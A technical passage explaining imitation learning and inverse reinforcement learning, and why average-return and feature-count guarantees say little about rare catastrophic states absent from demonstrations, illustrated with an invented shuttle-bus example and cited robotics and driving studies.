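# Rare catastrophic states missing from demonstrations, and what guarantees on learned policies can say about them

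## Learning a policy from demonstrations: background and a running example

Imitation learning is a family of methods for teaching a machine a task by example. A person or an existing program performs the task many times while a computer records each situation and the action that followed. A learning algorithm then turns the recordings into a rule for choosing actions. Engineers have trained robot arms, game characters and self-driving vehicles this way. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, gives some typical reasons for using imitation learning: a good numerical score for the task may be hard to design, or learning by trial and error may be unsafe. The person or program that performs the task is called the demonstrator or expert, though neither word implies that the behaviour is the best possible.

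For some of these methods, researchers can prove that the learned rule will do nearly as well as the demonstrator on average. Whether such a proof implies anything about a danger that occurs in none of the recordings depends on how the danger comes about and on exactly what the proof bounds. The common view that it implies nothing is correct only in some cases.

### States, actions and returns

Most of the theory rests on the Markov decision process, a model of an agent that acts step by step in a partly random world. At each step the world is in some state $s$, which for a vehicle might consist of its position, its speed and the positions of everything nearby. The agent picks an action $a$, the world moves to a new state $s'$ with transition probability $p(s' \mid s, a)$, and the agent receives a reward $r(s, a)$, a number that measures how desirable that step was. "Markov" means we assume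 the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, as Santana works out, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 10.

A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities of actions $\pi(a \mid s)$, for every state. One run of $T$ steps produces a trajectory $\tau$, the sequence of states and actions from start to finish. If $\rho(s_0)$ is the probability of starting in state $s_0$, the probability of a whole trajectory is

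$$P(\tau) = \rho(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{T-1} \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\, p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

Each step contributes one factor from the policy and one from the world. Two drivers on the same road share every $p$ and differ only in their $\pi$. Santana illustrates the same division with an object that may move because the agent pushes it or because gravity pulls it down whatever the agent does.

The return of a run is its discounted total reward, and the expected return $J(\pi)$ is the average of that total over all the runs the policy might produce. Another way to write it uses the state distribution $d_t^{\pi}(s)$, the probability that a run under $\pi$ is in state $s$ at step $t$:

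$$J(\pi) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \sum_s d_t^{\pi}(s) \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, r(s,a).$$

In this form, $J(\pi)$ is an average, so a state that the policy reaches with probability zero contributes nothing to it, however low the state's reward. A state that the policy reaches with a tiny probability contributes a tiny amount, unless the harm there is enormous. A policy's support is the set of states that it reaches with probability above zero.

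### Copying actions or inferring a reward

Behaviour cloning, which *TSD* (2026) calls the most popular form of imitation learning, trains a policy to copy the demonstrator's actions. The algorithm splits $N$ trajectories of $T$ steps each into $NT$ pairs, each containing a state and the action the demonstrator took there. When there are only a few possible actions, the usual penalty for a pair is $-\ln \pi(a \mid s)$, where $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability the policy gives the demonstrator's action. The penalty is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9 and about 4.6 when it is 0.01. Training minimises the average penalty over all the pairs. The usual derivation treats the pairs as independent, and Santana points out that this ignores the correlation between consecutive steps. A million pairs from a thousand trips therefore carry much less information about rare events than a million separate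 trips would.

A state that does not occur in the data adds no term to this average. The trained policy still produces an action there, since a neural network gives an output for any input, but training has not tested that action. Whether it is sensible depends on how the network generalises. Pomerleau's *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes an early example, ALVINN, a small network trained to steer a converted van by watching a person drive for about five minutes. It could then follow stretches of road it had never encountered. But on a dirt road with a ditch along the right-hand side, the network came to rely on the ditch to find its direction. When the van drove the same road the other way, with the ditch on the left, it swerved from side to side.

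Inverse reinforcement learning first infers a reward function that would explain the demonstrator's behaviour, then computes a policy that earns as much of that reward as possible. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) compares this approach with behavioural cloning, using the example of a robot that has to cross a city quickly. A cloned policy learns to turn right at a particular junction, and can fail at a junction where the expert never drove. A policy built on an inferred reward could instead learn that the expert prefers roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, and apply that preference to streets outside the data.

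The drawback of that reach is that the demonstrations do not determine the reward. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it is consistent with any behaviour, and Gammelli and colleagues note that many less trivial rewards can share the same optimal policy. Algorithms therefore need another criterion for choosing among them. One influential approach avoids the choice by matching the demonstrator's feature counts, which are the expected totals over a run of quantities such as distance driven or time spent off the road. The ambiguity matters for hazards because, if a driver had no reason to go near a cliff, a reward function that penalises falling off it and one that ignores the cliff may fit the driving equally well.

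### What a guarantee on a learned policy consists of

Write $\pi_E$ for the demonstrator's policy and $\hat\pi$ for the learned one. A typical theorem then has this shape: with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the $N$ demonstrations,

$$J(\pi_E) - J(\hat\pi) \le \varepsilon.$$

Under this demonstrator-relative bound, the learned policy's expected return is at most $\varepsilon$ below the demonstrator's. Both expected returns are averages over runs, so this guarantee does not bound the return of the worst run or the return from any particular state.

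Such a statement involves two sources of randomness. The first is the data, since another week of recording would have produced different trajectories, and $\delta$ is the probability of drawing data so unrepresentative that the bound fails. The second is each later run of the policy, which the expectation inside $J$ already averages over. So $\delta = 0.05$ does not mean a 5% chance of an accident, and a smaller $\delta$ makes the claim about the average more reliable without making any single run safer.

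A guarantee also depends on its assumptions. Usually the recorded runs must be independent draws from one demonstrator's behaviour, and the world must behave the same way during use as it did during recording. Other assumptions vary by theorem. Some results assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, and others that the demonstrator's policy belongs to a known class.

An offline bound uses only the recorded data, with no further access to the expert or the environment. Other guarantees come from trial runs of the finished policy. In *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024) compute a lower bound on a cloned robot policy's success rate from a small number of runs. The method needs no knowledge of the policy, its training data or the physics, but it requires the outcomes to be independent and identically distributed. Testers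 can easily break that condition without noticing, for example by stopping once enough runs have gone well or by continuing to test as the daylight fades.

Robotics researchers commonly report fewer than 50 runs, which can establish little about rare failures. Even if a policy succeeds in all 50 of 50 runs, the standard exact method supports, at 95% confidence, a success rate of at least about 94% (the solution of $p^{50} = 0.05$), so a failure rate of nearly 6% is still possible. Where the score is continuous, Vincent and colleagues also bound the whole distribution of performance, because a policy with a good average can still have a long tail of very poor runs. A bound on the average alone would not distinguish that policy from one that is slightly mediocre every time.

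### The shuttle

In this invented example, a company wants a shuttle bus to learn to drive a fixed route from a skilled human driver. It records $N = 1{,}000$ trips of $T = 1{,}000$ decisions each, which gives a million state-action pairs. A catastrophe is harm that later good behaviour cannot make up for. A trip has an undiscounted return of 0 if a catastrophe occurs and 1 otherwise.

The route has two dangers. On one trip in 10,000, a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van, and the human driver always brakes in time. This is an external hazard, meaning one that occurs at the same rate whoever is acting. The road also runs beside an unguarded drop, which the driver never approaches. The drop is a deviation hazard, a dangerous state that a vehicle reaches only by acting differently from the demonstrator. In the formula for a trajectory's probability, how often the pedestrian steps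 out depends on the world's factors $p$, while whether the vehicle reaches the drop depends on the policy's factors $\pi$.

The chance that none of the 1,000 recorded trips includes the pedestrian is

$$(1 - 0.0001)^{1000} \approx 0.905.$$

So about nine out of ten such data sets contain no example of the driver braking for a pedestrian who steps out. If a fleet of shuttles running the learned policy makes 100,000 trips, the expected number of encounters is $100{,}000 \times 0.0001 = 10$, and the chance of no encounter is below one in 20,000. Whether an encounter becomes a collision depends on what the policy does in a state that its training data very probably lacked.

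Even a data set that happens to include the pedestrian may not help much. Suppose the pedestrian appears in one recorded trip and the braking takes ten decisions. Those are ten pairs in a million, so if a cloning algorithm minimises an average penalty, getting them wrong barely raises that average.

If the company recorded 100,000 trips instead of 1,000, it could expect about ten pedestrians in the data but still no approach to the edge of the drop. The pedestrian is within the driver's support and is missing from most samples only by chance, but the drop is outside the support, so no amount of ordinary driving will supply an example of it. The learned policy's probability of reaching the drop depends on the policy's own mistakes, and on whether one mistake leads to unfamiliar states and further mistakes, which researchers call compounding error.

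The division is less clear on a real street than in the example. If the shuttle passes the van faster or closer than the human driver did, pedestrians step out just as often, but the shuttle has less room to stop. The pedestrian's appearance is external, but the driver may never have risked the state "pedestrian two metres ahead at full speed". Many real accidents are probably mixed in this way.

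### Why demonstrations leave hazards out

Both gaps turned up in the ALVINN project. Pomerleau observed that because a person steers down the middle of the road, the network never receives an example of recovering from a bad position, although it will sometimes stray into one when it drives by itself. This is a deviation-type gap, caused by the demonstrator's skill. The project addressed it by shifting and rotating each camera image in software to create 14 more views, as if the van were up to 1.25 metres to one side or pointed up to 6 degrees off course, each with a corrected steering direction. This worked because the designer could calculate the correct steering for positions in which nobody had driven.

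The other gap arose because some situations were rare. Pomerleau (1992), in *Progress in Neural Network-based Vision for Autonomous Robot Driving*, reported that a typical four-minute training drive included few if any passing cars, and that a passing car could later make the network drive erratically. Adding modelled examples of infrequent situations to the training set also helped here. A network trained this way over two miles of highway went on to drive 21.2 miles at up to 55 miles per hour.

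Far larger data sets have not removed the problem. Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang (2026), in *CriticalScenes*, note that safety-critical interactions are rare in recorded driving, which leaves planning systems with few examples of evasive action. They turned ordinary recordings into synthetic near-collisions and trained two planners on those. One planner's collision rate in a separate test of dangerous situations fell from 52.7% to 28.2%, though the benefit varied between the two. For robots more generally, *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) notes that normal demonstrations rarely include the states in which a robot needs to recover. Staging such states on purpose is expensive. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, point out that a failed attempt may damage an object or leave the robot unable to continue with its plan.

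Selecting episodes after recording removes further failures from the data. In *Mind2Act World* (2026), a benchmark for robot manipulation, a scripted program supplies 4,500 demonstrations. The collection software keeps an episode only if it earns full marks and the robot's arms never touch each other or themselves, and it replaces any episode it discards. This filtering is sensible because a cloning algorithm would copy errors too, and Gammelli and colleagues describe keeping only the highest-scoring fraction of trajectories as a common technique. In *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) find that most robot data sets are strongly biased towards success, with failures and near-failures often thrown away or only coarsely labelled.

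Some researchers do keep failed episodes. *Rollout then Recycle* (2026) released 3,718 robot episodes, of which 2,288 are failures. But those failures all came from learned policies under test, and the 600 human demonstrations in the same collection are all labeled "successful".

Filtering also undermines a guarantee's assumptions, because the remaining runs are no longer a random sample of what the demonstrator does. Suppose the shuttle company scores trips for passenger comfort and deletes every one with hard braking. This removes every trip with a pedestrian, so the chance that the data contain no pedestrian rises from 0.905 to 1, and recording more trips doesn't lower it. A larger data set would eventually have included this external hazard, but after filtering it is as absent as the drop. Someone calculating a bound from the remaining recordings could not tell from them that any trips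 had been deleted.

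## What bounds on feature counts guarantee, and which catastrophes they allow

*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) showed that a policy with nearly the same feature counts as the demonstrator's also earns nearly the same return, even if the true reward function remains unknown. Gammelli and colleagues still teach the guarantee in much the same form.

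### From matched counts to a matched return

Suppose engineers can list $k$ features of a state, each with a value between 0 and 1. For the shuttle, one feature might be 1 whenever the vehicle is in the left lane, and another might be 1 in any step with a collision. Abbeel and Ng assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of these features,

$$R^*(s) = w^* \cdot \phi(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} w^*_i\, \phi_i(s).$$

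Nobody needs to know the weights $w^*$, but their absolute values must add up to at most 1. A policy's feature counts are the $k$ numbers

$$\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \phi(s_t) \,\Big|\, \pi\Big].$$

Putting the weighted sum into the definition of expected return, and moving the constant weights outside the average, gives

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, w^* \cdot \phi(s_t) \,\Big|\, \pi\Big] = w^* \cdot \mu(\pi).$$

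So two policies with equal counts have equal expected returns, whatever the weights. If the counts are only close, with $\|\mu(\pi_E) - \mu(\hat\pi)\|_2 \le \varepsilon$, then

$$|J(\pi_E) - J(\hat\pi)| = |w^* \cdot (\mu(\pi_E) - \mu(\hat\pi))| \le \|w^*\|_2\, \|\mu(\pi_E) - \mu(\hat\pi)\|_2 \le \varepsilon.$$

The first inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz, which bounds the dot product of two vectors by the product of their lengths. The second holds because a vector's length is at most the sum of the absolute values of its entries, which here is at most 1.

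The same bound holds for every permitted set of weights, whether passengers care mostly about speed or only about collisions.

### How the algorithm finds a matching policy

The algorithm starts with an arbitrary policy and computes its feature counts. It then finds the weights under which the demonstrator outscores every policy found so far by the widest margin. If that margin is at most $\varepsilon$, the algorithm stops. Otherwise it uses reinforcement learning to compute the best policy for those weights, adds that policy's counts to those already computed, and searches for new weights. Abbeel and Ng prove that it stops after on the order of $\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)\varepsilon}$ rounds.

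The algorithm returns a list of policies, and it may be that none of them matches the demonstrator's average counts on its own. A person can inspect them and choose one, or the algorithm can mix them by drawing one at random at the start of each run and following it to the end. The mixture's average counts match the demonstrator's, but its individual runs may not resemble the demonstrator's runs. Suppose the human driver always passes the parked van at 20 km/h. A mixture that passes at 10 km/h on half the trips and 30 km/h on the other half has the same average speed, but on the fast trips the shuttle needs a much longer distance to stop than at 20 km/h.

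This procedure uses only $k$ averages from the demonstrations. With 15 features, the shuttle company's million state-action pairs are reduced to 15 numbers. Everything else comes from a model of the road in which the algorithm can try out policies, so the method can choose actions even in states the demonstrations don't cover. In a grid world of 128 by 128 cells, Abbeel and Ng's learner came close to the expert's performance after far fewer demonstrations than a program that copied the expert's action in familiar cells and moved at random elsewhere.

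### How many demonstrations the theorem asks for

The demonstrator's true counts are unknown, so the algorithm works with averages over $N$ recorded runs. Abbeel and Ng show that the learned policy's expected return is within $\varepsilon$ of the demonstrator's, with probability at least $1-\delta$, if

$$N \ge \frac{2k}{(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\,\log\frac{2k}{\delta}.$$

The proof bounds the sampling error in each feature using Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent bounded numbers is likely to be from its expectation. It then adds up the $k$ failure probabilities. Half of $\varepsilon$ covers this sampling error, and the other half covers the algorithm's error in matching the feature counts.

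The normalised error $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)$ expresses $\varepsilon$ as a fraction of the largest possible count, $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 when $\gamma = 0.99$. For $k = 15$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the formula gives about 1.9 million demonstrations at a normalised error of 0.01, and about 19 billion at 0.0001. With the shuttle company's 1,000 demonstrations, the normalised error is about 0.44, so the guarantee is that the return falls short by no more than 44% of the largest possible return.

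These numbers are sufficient, and a particular problem may need far fewer, but the quadratic growth is unavoidable in general. *Optimistically Optimistic Exploration for Provably Efficient Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) proves that, on the hardest problems, the amount of expert data must grow at least in proportion to $1/((1-\gamma)\varepsilon)^2$, even for a learner that knows exactly how the world behaves.

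*A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (Syed and Schapire, 2007) improves on Abbeel and Ng's algorithm by treating the problem as a game in which one player picks a policy and an opponent picks the weights that make it look worst relative to the expert. The number of rounds then grows with $\ln k$ instead of $k \ln k$. The number of demonstrations required also loses the factor $k$ outside the logarithm, though Syed and Schapire believe the same analysis would apply to Abbeel and Ng's algorithm. With 15 features the saving is modest, because they divide the tolerance into thirds. Ignoring other sources of error, their formula gives about 1.2 million demonstrations, compared with 1.9 million from the older one.

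More important for safety, their guarantee is one-sided:

$$J(\hat\pi) \ge J(\pi_E) + v^* - \varepsilon, \qquad v^* \ge 0.$$

Abbeel and Ng's learner performs about as well as the expert, whether a little better or a little worse, so it copies a bad driver's faults. Syed and Schapire ask the designer to say whether more of each feature is better or worse, and their learner can then beat the expert by an amount $v^*$. In their driving game, a deliberately bad expert hit cars 2.23 times per second. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm reproduced that rate exactly, while Syed and Schapire's produced a policy with no collisions. When the expert drove fast and ignored collisions, however, Syed and Schapire's policy had 0.5 collisions per second, which was better than the expert's 1.1 but still dangerous.

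### Harm that is rare, late or too cheap

We give the shuttle a feature that is 1 in the step when a catastrophe happens and 0 in every other step, with a weight close to −1. We ignore discounting for now and assume that all feature counts are known exactly.

A policy that never brakes for the pedestrian causes a catastrophe on one trip in 10,000. The human driver causes none, so the two expected returns differ by 0.0001. A guarantee that the expected returns differ by at most $\varepsilon$ therefore allows this policy whenever $\varepsilon$ is 0.0001 or more, even though the policy would hit about ten people in the fleet's 100,000 trips. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the guarantee allows a policy that causes a thousand catastrophes over the same number of trips.

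Some evidence suggests that imitation does worse in the tail than on average. *RAIL* (Santara, Naik and colleagues, 2017) studied generative adversarial imitation learning, a relative of feature matching in which a second network tries to tell the learner's state-action pairs from the expert's. It compared the average cost of the worst tenth of runs on five simulated control tasks. The learned policy did worse than the expert on four of them. In a task where an arm reaches for a target, for example, its average cost was 13.25, against the expert's 6.34. The learned policy did better than the expert on the fifth, a walking task. Each average covers only about five runs, the worst tenth of 50. Adding a penalty for bad tails to the training objective improved the result on all five tasks. *Risk-Sensitive Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2018) states more generally that risk-neutral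 imitation cannot ensure that a learner does as well as the expert on a measure of tail risk.

Discounting weakens the bound further. Since $0.99^{500}$ is about 0.007, a catastrophe halfway through a 1,000-step trip adds less than a hundredth as much to the count as one at the start. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the normalised error of 0.0001, which required 19 billion demonstrations, corresponds to $\varepsilon = 0.01$. A shuttle that hit someone at step 500 of every trip, and then drove on as before, would satisfy that bound. A normalised error of 0.01 would require 1.9 million demonstrations and corresponds to $\varepsilon = 1$. Since a single event can add at most 1 to the count, no policy could violate the resulting bound on this feature.

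The company could partly fix this by keeping the feature at 1 from the catastrophe to the end of the trip. An event at step 500 would then add about 0.65 to the feature count instead of 0.007. A crash that ends the trip also changes the other feature counts, because the shuttle stops accumulating time in its lane. A discount factor closer to 1 helps too, but because of the factor $(1-\gamma)^2$ in the sample formula, raising $\gamma$ from 0.99 to 0.999 multiplies the number of demonstrations by 100 for the same $\varepsilon$.

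The limit on the weights also caps the penalty for any single step at 1, however terrible that step is. The cap only sets the units of reward, but $\varepsilon$ is measured in the same units. Suppose a fatal collision is as bad as a million steps of uncomfortable driving. If the collision weight is near −1, the discomfort weight is about −0.000001, and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01 equals the penalty for 10,000 uncomfortable steps. Reducing $\varepsilon$ to the penalty for one such step would multiply the number of demonstrations required by 100 million. No set of weights can represent the view that a death is worse than any amount of discomfort.

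### Harm that no feature records

If the engineers forget a feature, the true reward is no longer a weighted sum of the features they listed. Abbeel and Ng allow for this with a residual, $R^*(s) = w^*\cdot\phi(s) + e(s)$, and note that performance degrades by at most order $\|e\|_\infty$. This is the sup norm, the largest absolute error in any state, however rarely a policy visits it. Syed and Schapire give the dependence on the discount factor $\gamma$ explicitly, adding $2\|e\|_\infty/(1-\gamma)$ to their bound.

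Suppose the shuttle's features cover lane, speed and distance to the next vehicle, and a position just over the edge of the drop has the same feature values as a safe position on the verge. Let the true reward be 0 on the verge and −1 over the edge. Any weighted sum of the features assigns both positions the same reward, so it must be wrong by at least 0.5 in one of them. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the extra allowance is then at least $2 \times 0.5/0.01 = 100$. If all rewards lie between −1 and 0, no two returns can differ by more than 100, so every policy satisfies the bound. In practice, a company that overlooked the drop would set the residual to zero and report a much smaller bound.

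Abbeel and Ng point out that a separate feature for every state and action can represent any reward function, but more features require more demonstrations. With a million features, the formula requires about 350 billion demonstrations at a normalised error of 0.01. Such features also carry no information from one state to another. In *Bootstrapping Apprenticeship Learning*, Boularias and Chaib-draa (2010) gave each of the 576 cells in a grid world its own feature. Their best feature-count method earned an average reward of about 0.10 per step, against 0.31 for the expert, because the demonstrations gave too little information about rewards in cells the expert had not visited.

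### Counts estimated from recordings

Errors in estimated feature counts can favour the dangerous policy. About nine in ten data sets of 1,000 trips contain no pedestrian stepping out. If the shuttle has one feature for hard braking and another for collisions, both counts are zero in such a data set. The driver's true braking count is 0.001 per trip, because a pedestrian steps out once in 10,000 trips and the braking lasts ten steps. A learned policy that brakes exactly as the driver does is therefore 0.001 away from the recorded counts. A policy that runs the pedestrian over has a braking count of zero and a collision count of 0.0001, so it is only 0.0001 away. An algorithm that matched the recorded counts as closely as possible would select the policy that runs the pedestrian over.

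The theorem still holds here because, at the sample sizes it requires, it allows enough sampling error to cover this mistake. Statisticians can also bound the total probability of states missing from the data, called the missing mass, but this bound does not correct the counts.

The effect of such errors depends on the problem. Boularias and Chaib-draa tested two other methods that rely on the same averages, using ten demonstrations of 50 steps each. In a grid of 256 cells with 64 features, the expert averaged 0.528 reward per step, while the two methods averaged 0.000 and 0.026. A simple program that copied the expert's action from the nearest cells in the demonstrations reached 0.520. Boularias and Chaib-draa attribute the two methods' failure to the averages and argue that any algorithm using them would do similarly badly. The sample is small, the recorded counts stop after a finite number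 of steps while the learner's continue indefinitely, and the averages leave out what the learner already knows about how the environment changes from step to step.

Their remedy assumes that the expert also acts optimally in unvisited states, and computes the missing part of the counts from the known dynamics. It raised one method's score from 0.000 to 0.525. With plain averages, that method already did well on a simulated racetrack where the car always started in the same place, because the demonstrations covered most of the states the car could reach. It failed with plain averages on a second track, where starting positions were random. The remedy worked on both tracks, but if its assumption about the expert were wrong in rare states, the error would carry over into the counts.

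Selecting which demonstrations to keep does more damage than keeping too few. In *Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning*, Zhou and Li (2017) built a grid world in which a fifth of moves randomly went in an unintended direction. Even the expert's policy had a 24.6% probability of entering an unsafe area within 64 steps. They gave Abbeel and Ng's algorithm 10,000 demonstrations, all of which avoided that area. A random sample of that many expert runs would almost certainly include some that entered it, so the recorded feature counts did not estimate the expert's behaviour. The learned policy entered the unsafe area with probability 82.6%.

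In their cart-pole task, where the goal is to balance a pole on a moving cart, a policy learned from 2,000 demonstrations without a violation broke the safety rule with probability 49.1%. It also kept the pole up longer, on average, than any of the safer policies they trained. Loose matching probably contributed to these failures, since their experiments used $\varepsilon = 10$ at $\gamma = 0.99$, a tenth of the largest possible count.

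### A model of the road without the drop

The algorithm computes the learner's counts in a model or simulator. If the company's simulator shows level grass where the real road has a drop, a policy that cuts across the grass will have a fall count of zero in simulation. Its simulated counts may match the driver's perfectly, and the bound holds in the simulator.

Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, worked out how accurate a simulator must be. They study a learner that matches the expert's visits to every state, and show that a mismatch in dynamics changes its return by at most

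$$\frac{\gamma\, R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\, d,$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest absolute reward. The distance $d$ comes from comparing the two sets of next-state probabilities: add up the absolute differences for each state and action, then take the largest sum. They also show that the bound is tight, so no smaller formula of this kind would hold in every case. At $\gamma = 0.99$ with rewards of at most 1, keeping the loss below 1 requires $d$ to be about 0.0001 or less. At the edge of the drop the simulator and the world disagree completely, so $d = 2$ and the formula gives 19,800, when no two returns can differ by more than 200. Because $d$ is a maximum over all states and actions, including those that no driver has tried, recordings of normal driving cannot establish that it is small.

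A cautious model can prevent some of these errors. Syed and Schapire sketch a version for unknown dynamics that estimates transitions only for state-action pairs the expert visits often, and sends every other pair to a "dead state". Steering towards the drop would lead to the dead state, so the model favours staying on the road. The model doesn't help with the pedestrian if the data contain too few encounters, because braking and not braking then both lead to the dead state. The number of demonstrations this version needs also grows with the cube of the number of states.

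### When the bound does limit an unseen hazard

Now suppose that falling off the drop is one of the features, that the model of the road is accurate, and that the driver's count for falls is zero. No entry of a vector can be larger than the vector's length, so if the two sets of counts are within $\varepsilon$ of each other, the learned policy's fall count is at most $\varepsilon$. In this case the theorem limits falls even though no demonstration contains one.

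Sampling error does not affect this limit. The algorithm matches the recorded count, so if that count is zero and the match is within $\varepsilon$, the limit holds whether the company recorded ten trips or a thousand. The protection comes from the accurate model and from the person who listed falling as a feature. The recordings contribute only the zero, which an engineer could have entered without them.

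Markov's inequality turns the count into a probability. For any random quantity $X$ that is never negative, $P(X \ge 1) \le \mathbb{E}[X]$. If $X$ is the number of hazardous steps in a trip and the count is undiscounted, the chance of at least one such step is at most $\varepsilon$. With discounting, a hazard in the last step of a $T$-step trip adds only $\gamma^{T-1}$ to the count, so

$$P(\text{at least one hazardous step}) \le \frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{\,T-1}}.$$

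For the shuttle at $\gamma = 0.99$, this multiplies $\varepsilon$ by about 23,000 when $T = 1{,}000$, but by only 2.7 for a trip of 100 steps.

Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, note that a suitable limit on expected cumulative cost can imply a limit on the probability of ever being unsafe, but that the two are not equivalent. An expected count of 0.01 could mean one hazardous step on 1% of trips, or a hundred on 0.01% of trips. Neither limit is a guarantee about every individual run, as *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states for its own constraint on expected cost.

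The argument can also cover a hazard missing from the feature list, provided a listed feature always occurs first. If the shuttle can reach the drop only by leaving the road, and "off the road" is a feature with a count of zero, then the limit on leaving the road also limits falling. Hitting the pedestrian has no such precursor, because the shuttle drives normally until the encounter. Only the collision feature can limit that hazard, and $\varepsilon$ must be below 0.0001 to exclude a policy that never brakes.

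*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) extends this idea to several demonstrators who have different goals but all respect the same unknown safety limits. Each limit caps an expected cost that is linear in known features. Any policy whose feature counts are a weighted average of the demonstrators' counts also respects the limits, since averaging numbers below a cap cannot produce one above it. For example, if every demonstrator has a fall count of exactly zero, so does every such policy. The paper also proves that any policy outside this set is unsafe under some costs consistent with all the demonstrations.

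In a simulated intersection, policies learned this way stayed within the limits, including when the task changed from turning to going straight on. Policies from inverse reinforcement learning mostly avoided crashes but ignored speed limits and safe distances. The safe method sometimes found no usable policy, and the car then stood still before the junction.

If the unsafe states are known, a learner can also check whether a policy is likely to reach them. Zhou and Li extended Abbeel and Ng's algorithm with a program that calculates each candidate policy's probability of reaching a listed unsafe state and returns the trajectories that reach one as examples to avoid. In a grid world, a 20% limit reduced this probability from 82.6% to 19.0%, and a 5% limit produced a policy with a probability of 4.2%. In the cart-pole task, a 5% limit cut the average time the pole stayed up from 165 steps to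 83. The calculation still depends on a list of unsafe states and a correct model.

### Two minutes of simulated driving

Abbeel and Ng also tried their method on a simulated highway where the car travels faster than all the other traffic. One of them drove for two minutes in each of several styles, and the simulator recorded 1,200 states at ten per second. There were 15 features, covering the car's lane and its distance from the nearest car in that lane, where a distance of zero meant a collision. In the "nice" style, the driver's highest priority was to avoid other cars. The algorithm ran for 30 rounds and a person chose one of the resulting policies. These are some of the normalised counts, with the weights that produced the chosen policy:

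| | Collision | Off road, left | Left lane | Middle lane | Right lane | Off road, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.1325 | 0.2033 | 0.5983 | 0.0658 |
| Learned policy | 0.0001 | 0.0004 | 0.0904 | 0.2287 | 0.6041 | 0.0764 |
| Weight | −0.0767 | −0.0439 | 0.0077 | 0.0078 | 0.0318 | −0.0035 |

Ignoring discounting, a collision count of 0.0001 means one colliding frame in 10,000, or about one every 17 minutes of driving at ten frames per second. This is a good imitation by the standards of the experiment, but it would be an appalling record on a real road. A collision is not a catastrophe in the simulator, where another of the demonstrated styles is to drive straight through every car in the middle lane and keep going.

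The teacher's count of zero collisions cannot establish whether the teacher or the learned policy was the safer driver. A single colliding frame in two minutes would have given a count of about 0.0008, so the recording was too short to measure a rate as low as the learned policy's.

The theorem does not explain the low collision count either. Its formula requires millions of demonstrations and there was only one, so it guarantees nothing here. Even if the teacher's counts were exact, the six counts in the table alone put the two drivers about 0.05 apart, almost entirely because they divided their time between lanes differently. A bound based on that distance would have allowed collisions in 5% of frames, 500 times the actual figure. The distance treats a difference in lane use as just as serious as an equal difference in collisions, so a worst-case bound built on it can rank driving policies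 in the wrong order. The learned policy probably avoided other cars because the simulator contained them, collision was a feature, and the algorithm had found a negative weight for it.

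## Confidence bounds when the reward is inferred from demonstrations

A bound on feature counts has to hold for every permitted set of weights, however implausible. A driver who keeps changing lanes to pass slower cars probably cares more about collisions than about lanes, but the bound must also cover a driver who cares only about being in the right-hand lane. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out which rewards are plausible given the demonstrator's choices, and then bound a policy's loss under nearly all of them.

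### From choices to a distribution over rewards

Like Abbeel and Ng, Brown and Niekum assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. The absolute values of the weights add up to exactly 1. They also assume that the demonstrator usually picks good actions but sometimes makes mistakes. Let $Q^*_R(s,a)$ be the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally from then on, if $R$ is the true reward. The probability of the recorded state-action pairs $D$ is then

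$$P(D \mid R) = \prod_{(s,a)\in D} \frac{e^{c\,Q^*_R(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{c\,Q^*_R(s,b)}}.$$

This is a softmax model, in which better actions are more likely and $c$ measures how reliable the demonstrator is. At $c = 0$ every action is equally likely. If one of two actions is better by 0.1, the demonstrator picks it 73% of the time at $c = 10$ and 99.3% of the time at $c = 50$.

Multiplying this likelihood by a prior distribution over rewards and rescaling gives the posterior distribution, which is the probability of each reward given the demonstrations. Brown and Niekum use a uniform prior. Since no simple formula describes the posterior, they draw samples from it with a Markov chain Monte Carlo algorithm. The algorithm starts from one set of weights, proposes a small change, and accepts or rejects it based on how it affects the posterior probability. Over many steps, it visits rewards roughly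 in proportion to their probability. Each proposal is slow to evaluate because computing $Q^*_R$ means finding the best policy for the new reward.

### From sampled rewards to a bound

For each sampled reward $R_i$, the method computes how much the learned policy loses compared with the best policy for that reward:

$$Z_i = \max_{\pi} J_{R_i}(\pi) - J_{R_i}(\hat\pi).$$

This is a stricter standard than a demonstrator-relative bound because the comparison is with an optimal policy. Brown and Niekum then bound the $\alpha$-quantile of these losses, called the value at risk in finance. At $\alpha = 0.95$, the loss has a 95% posterior probability of being no larger than this quantile.

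A finite sample only estimates the quantile, so they move a little further up the sorted list of losses. With $M$ samples, the bound is the $k$-th smallest loss, where

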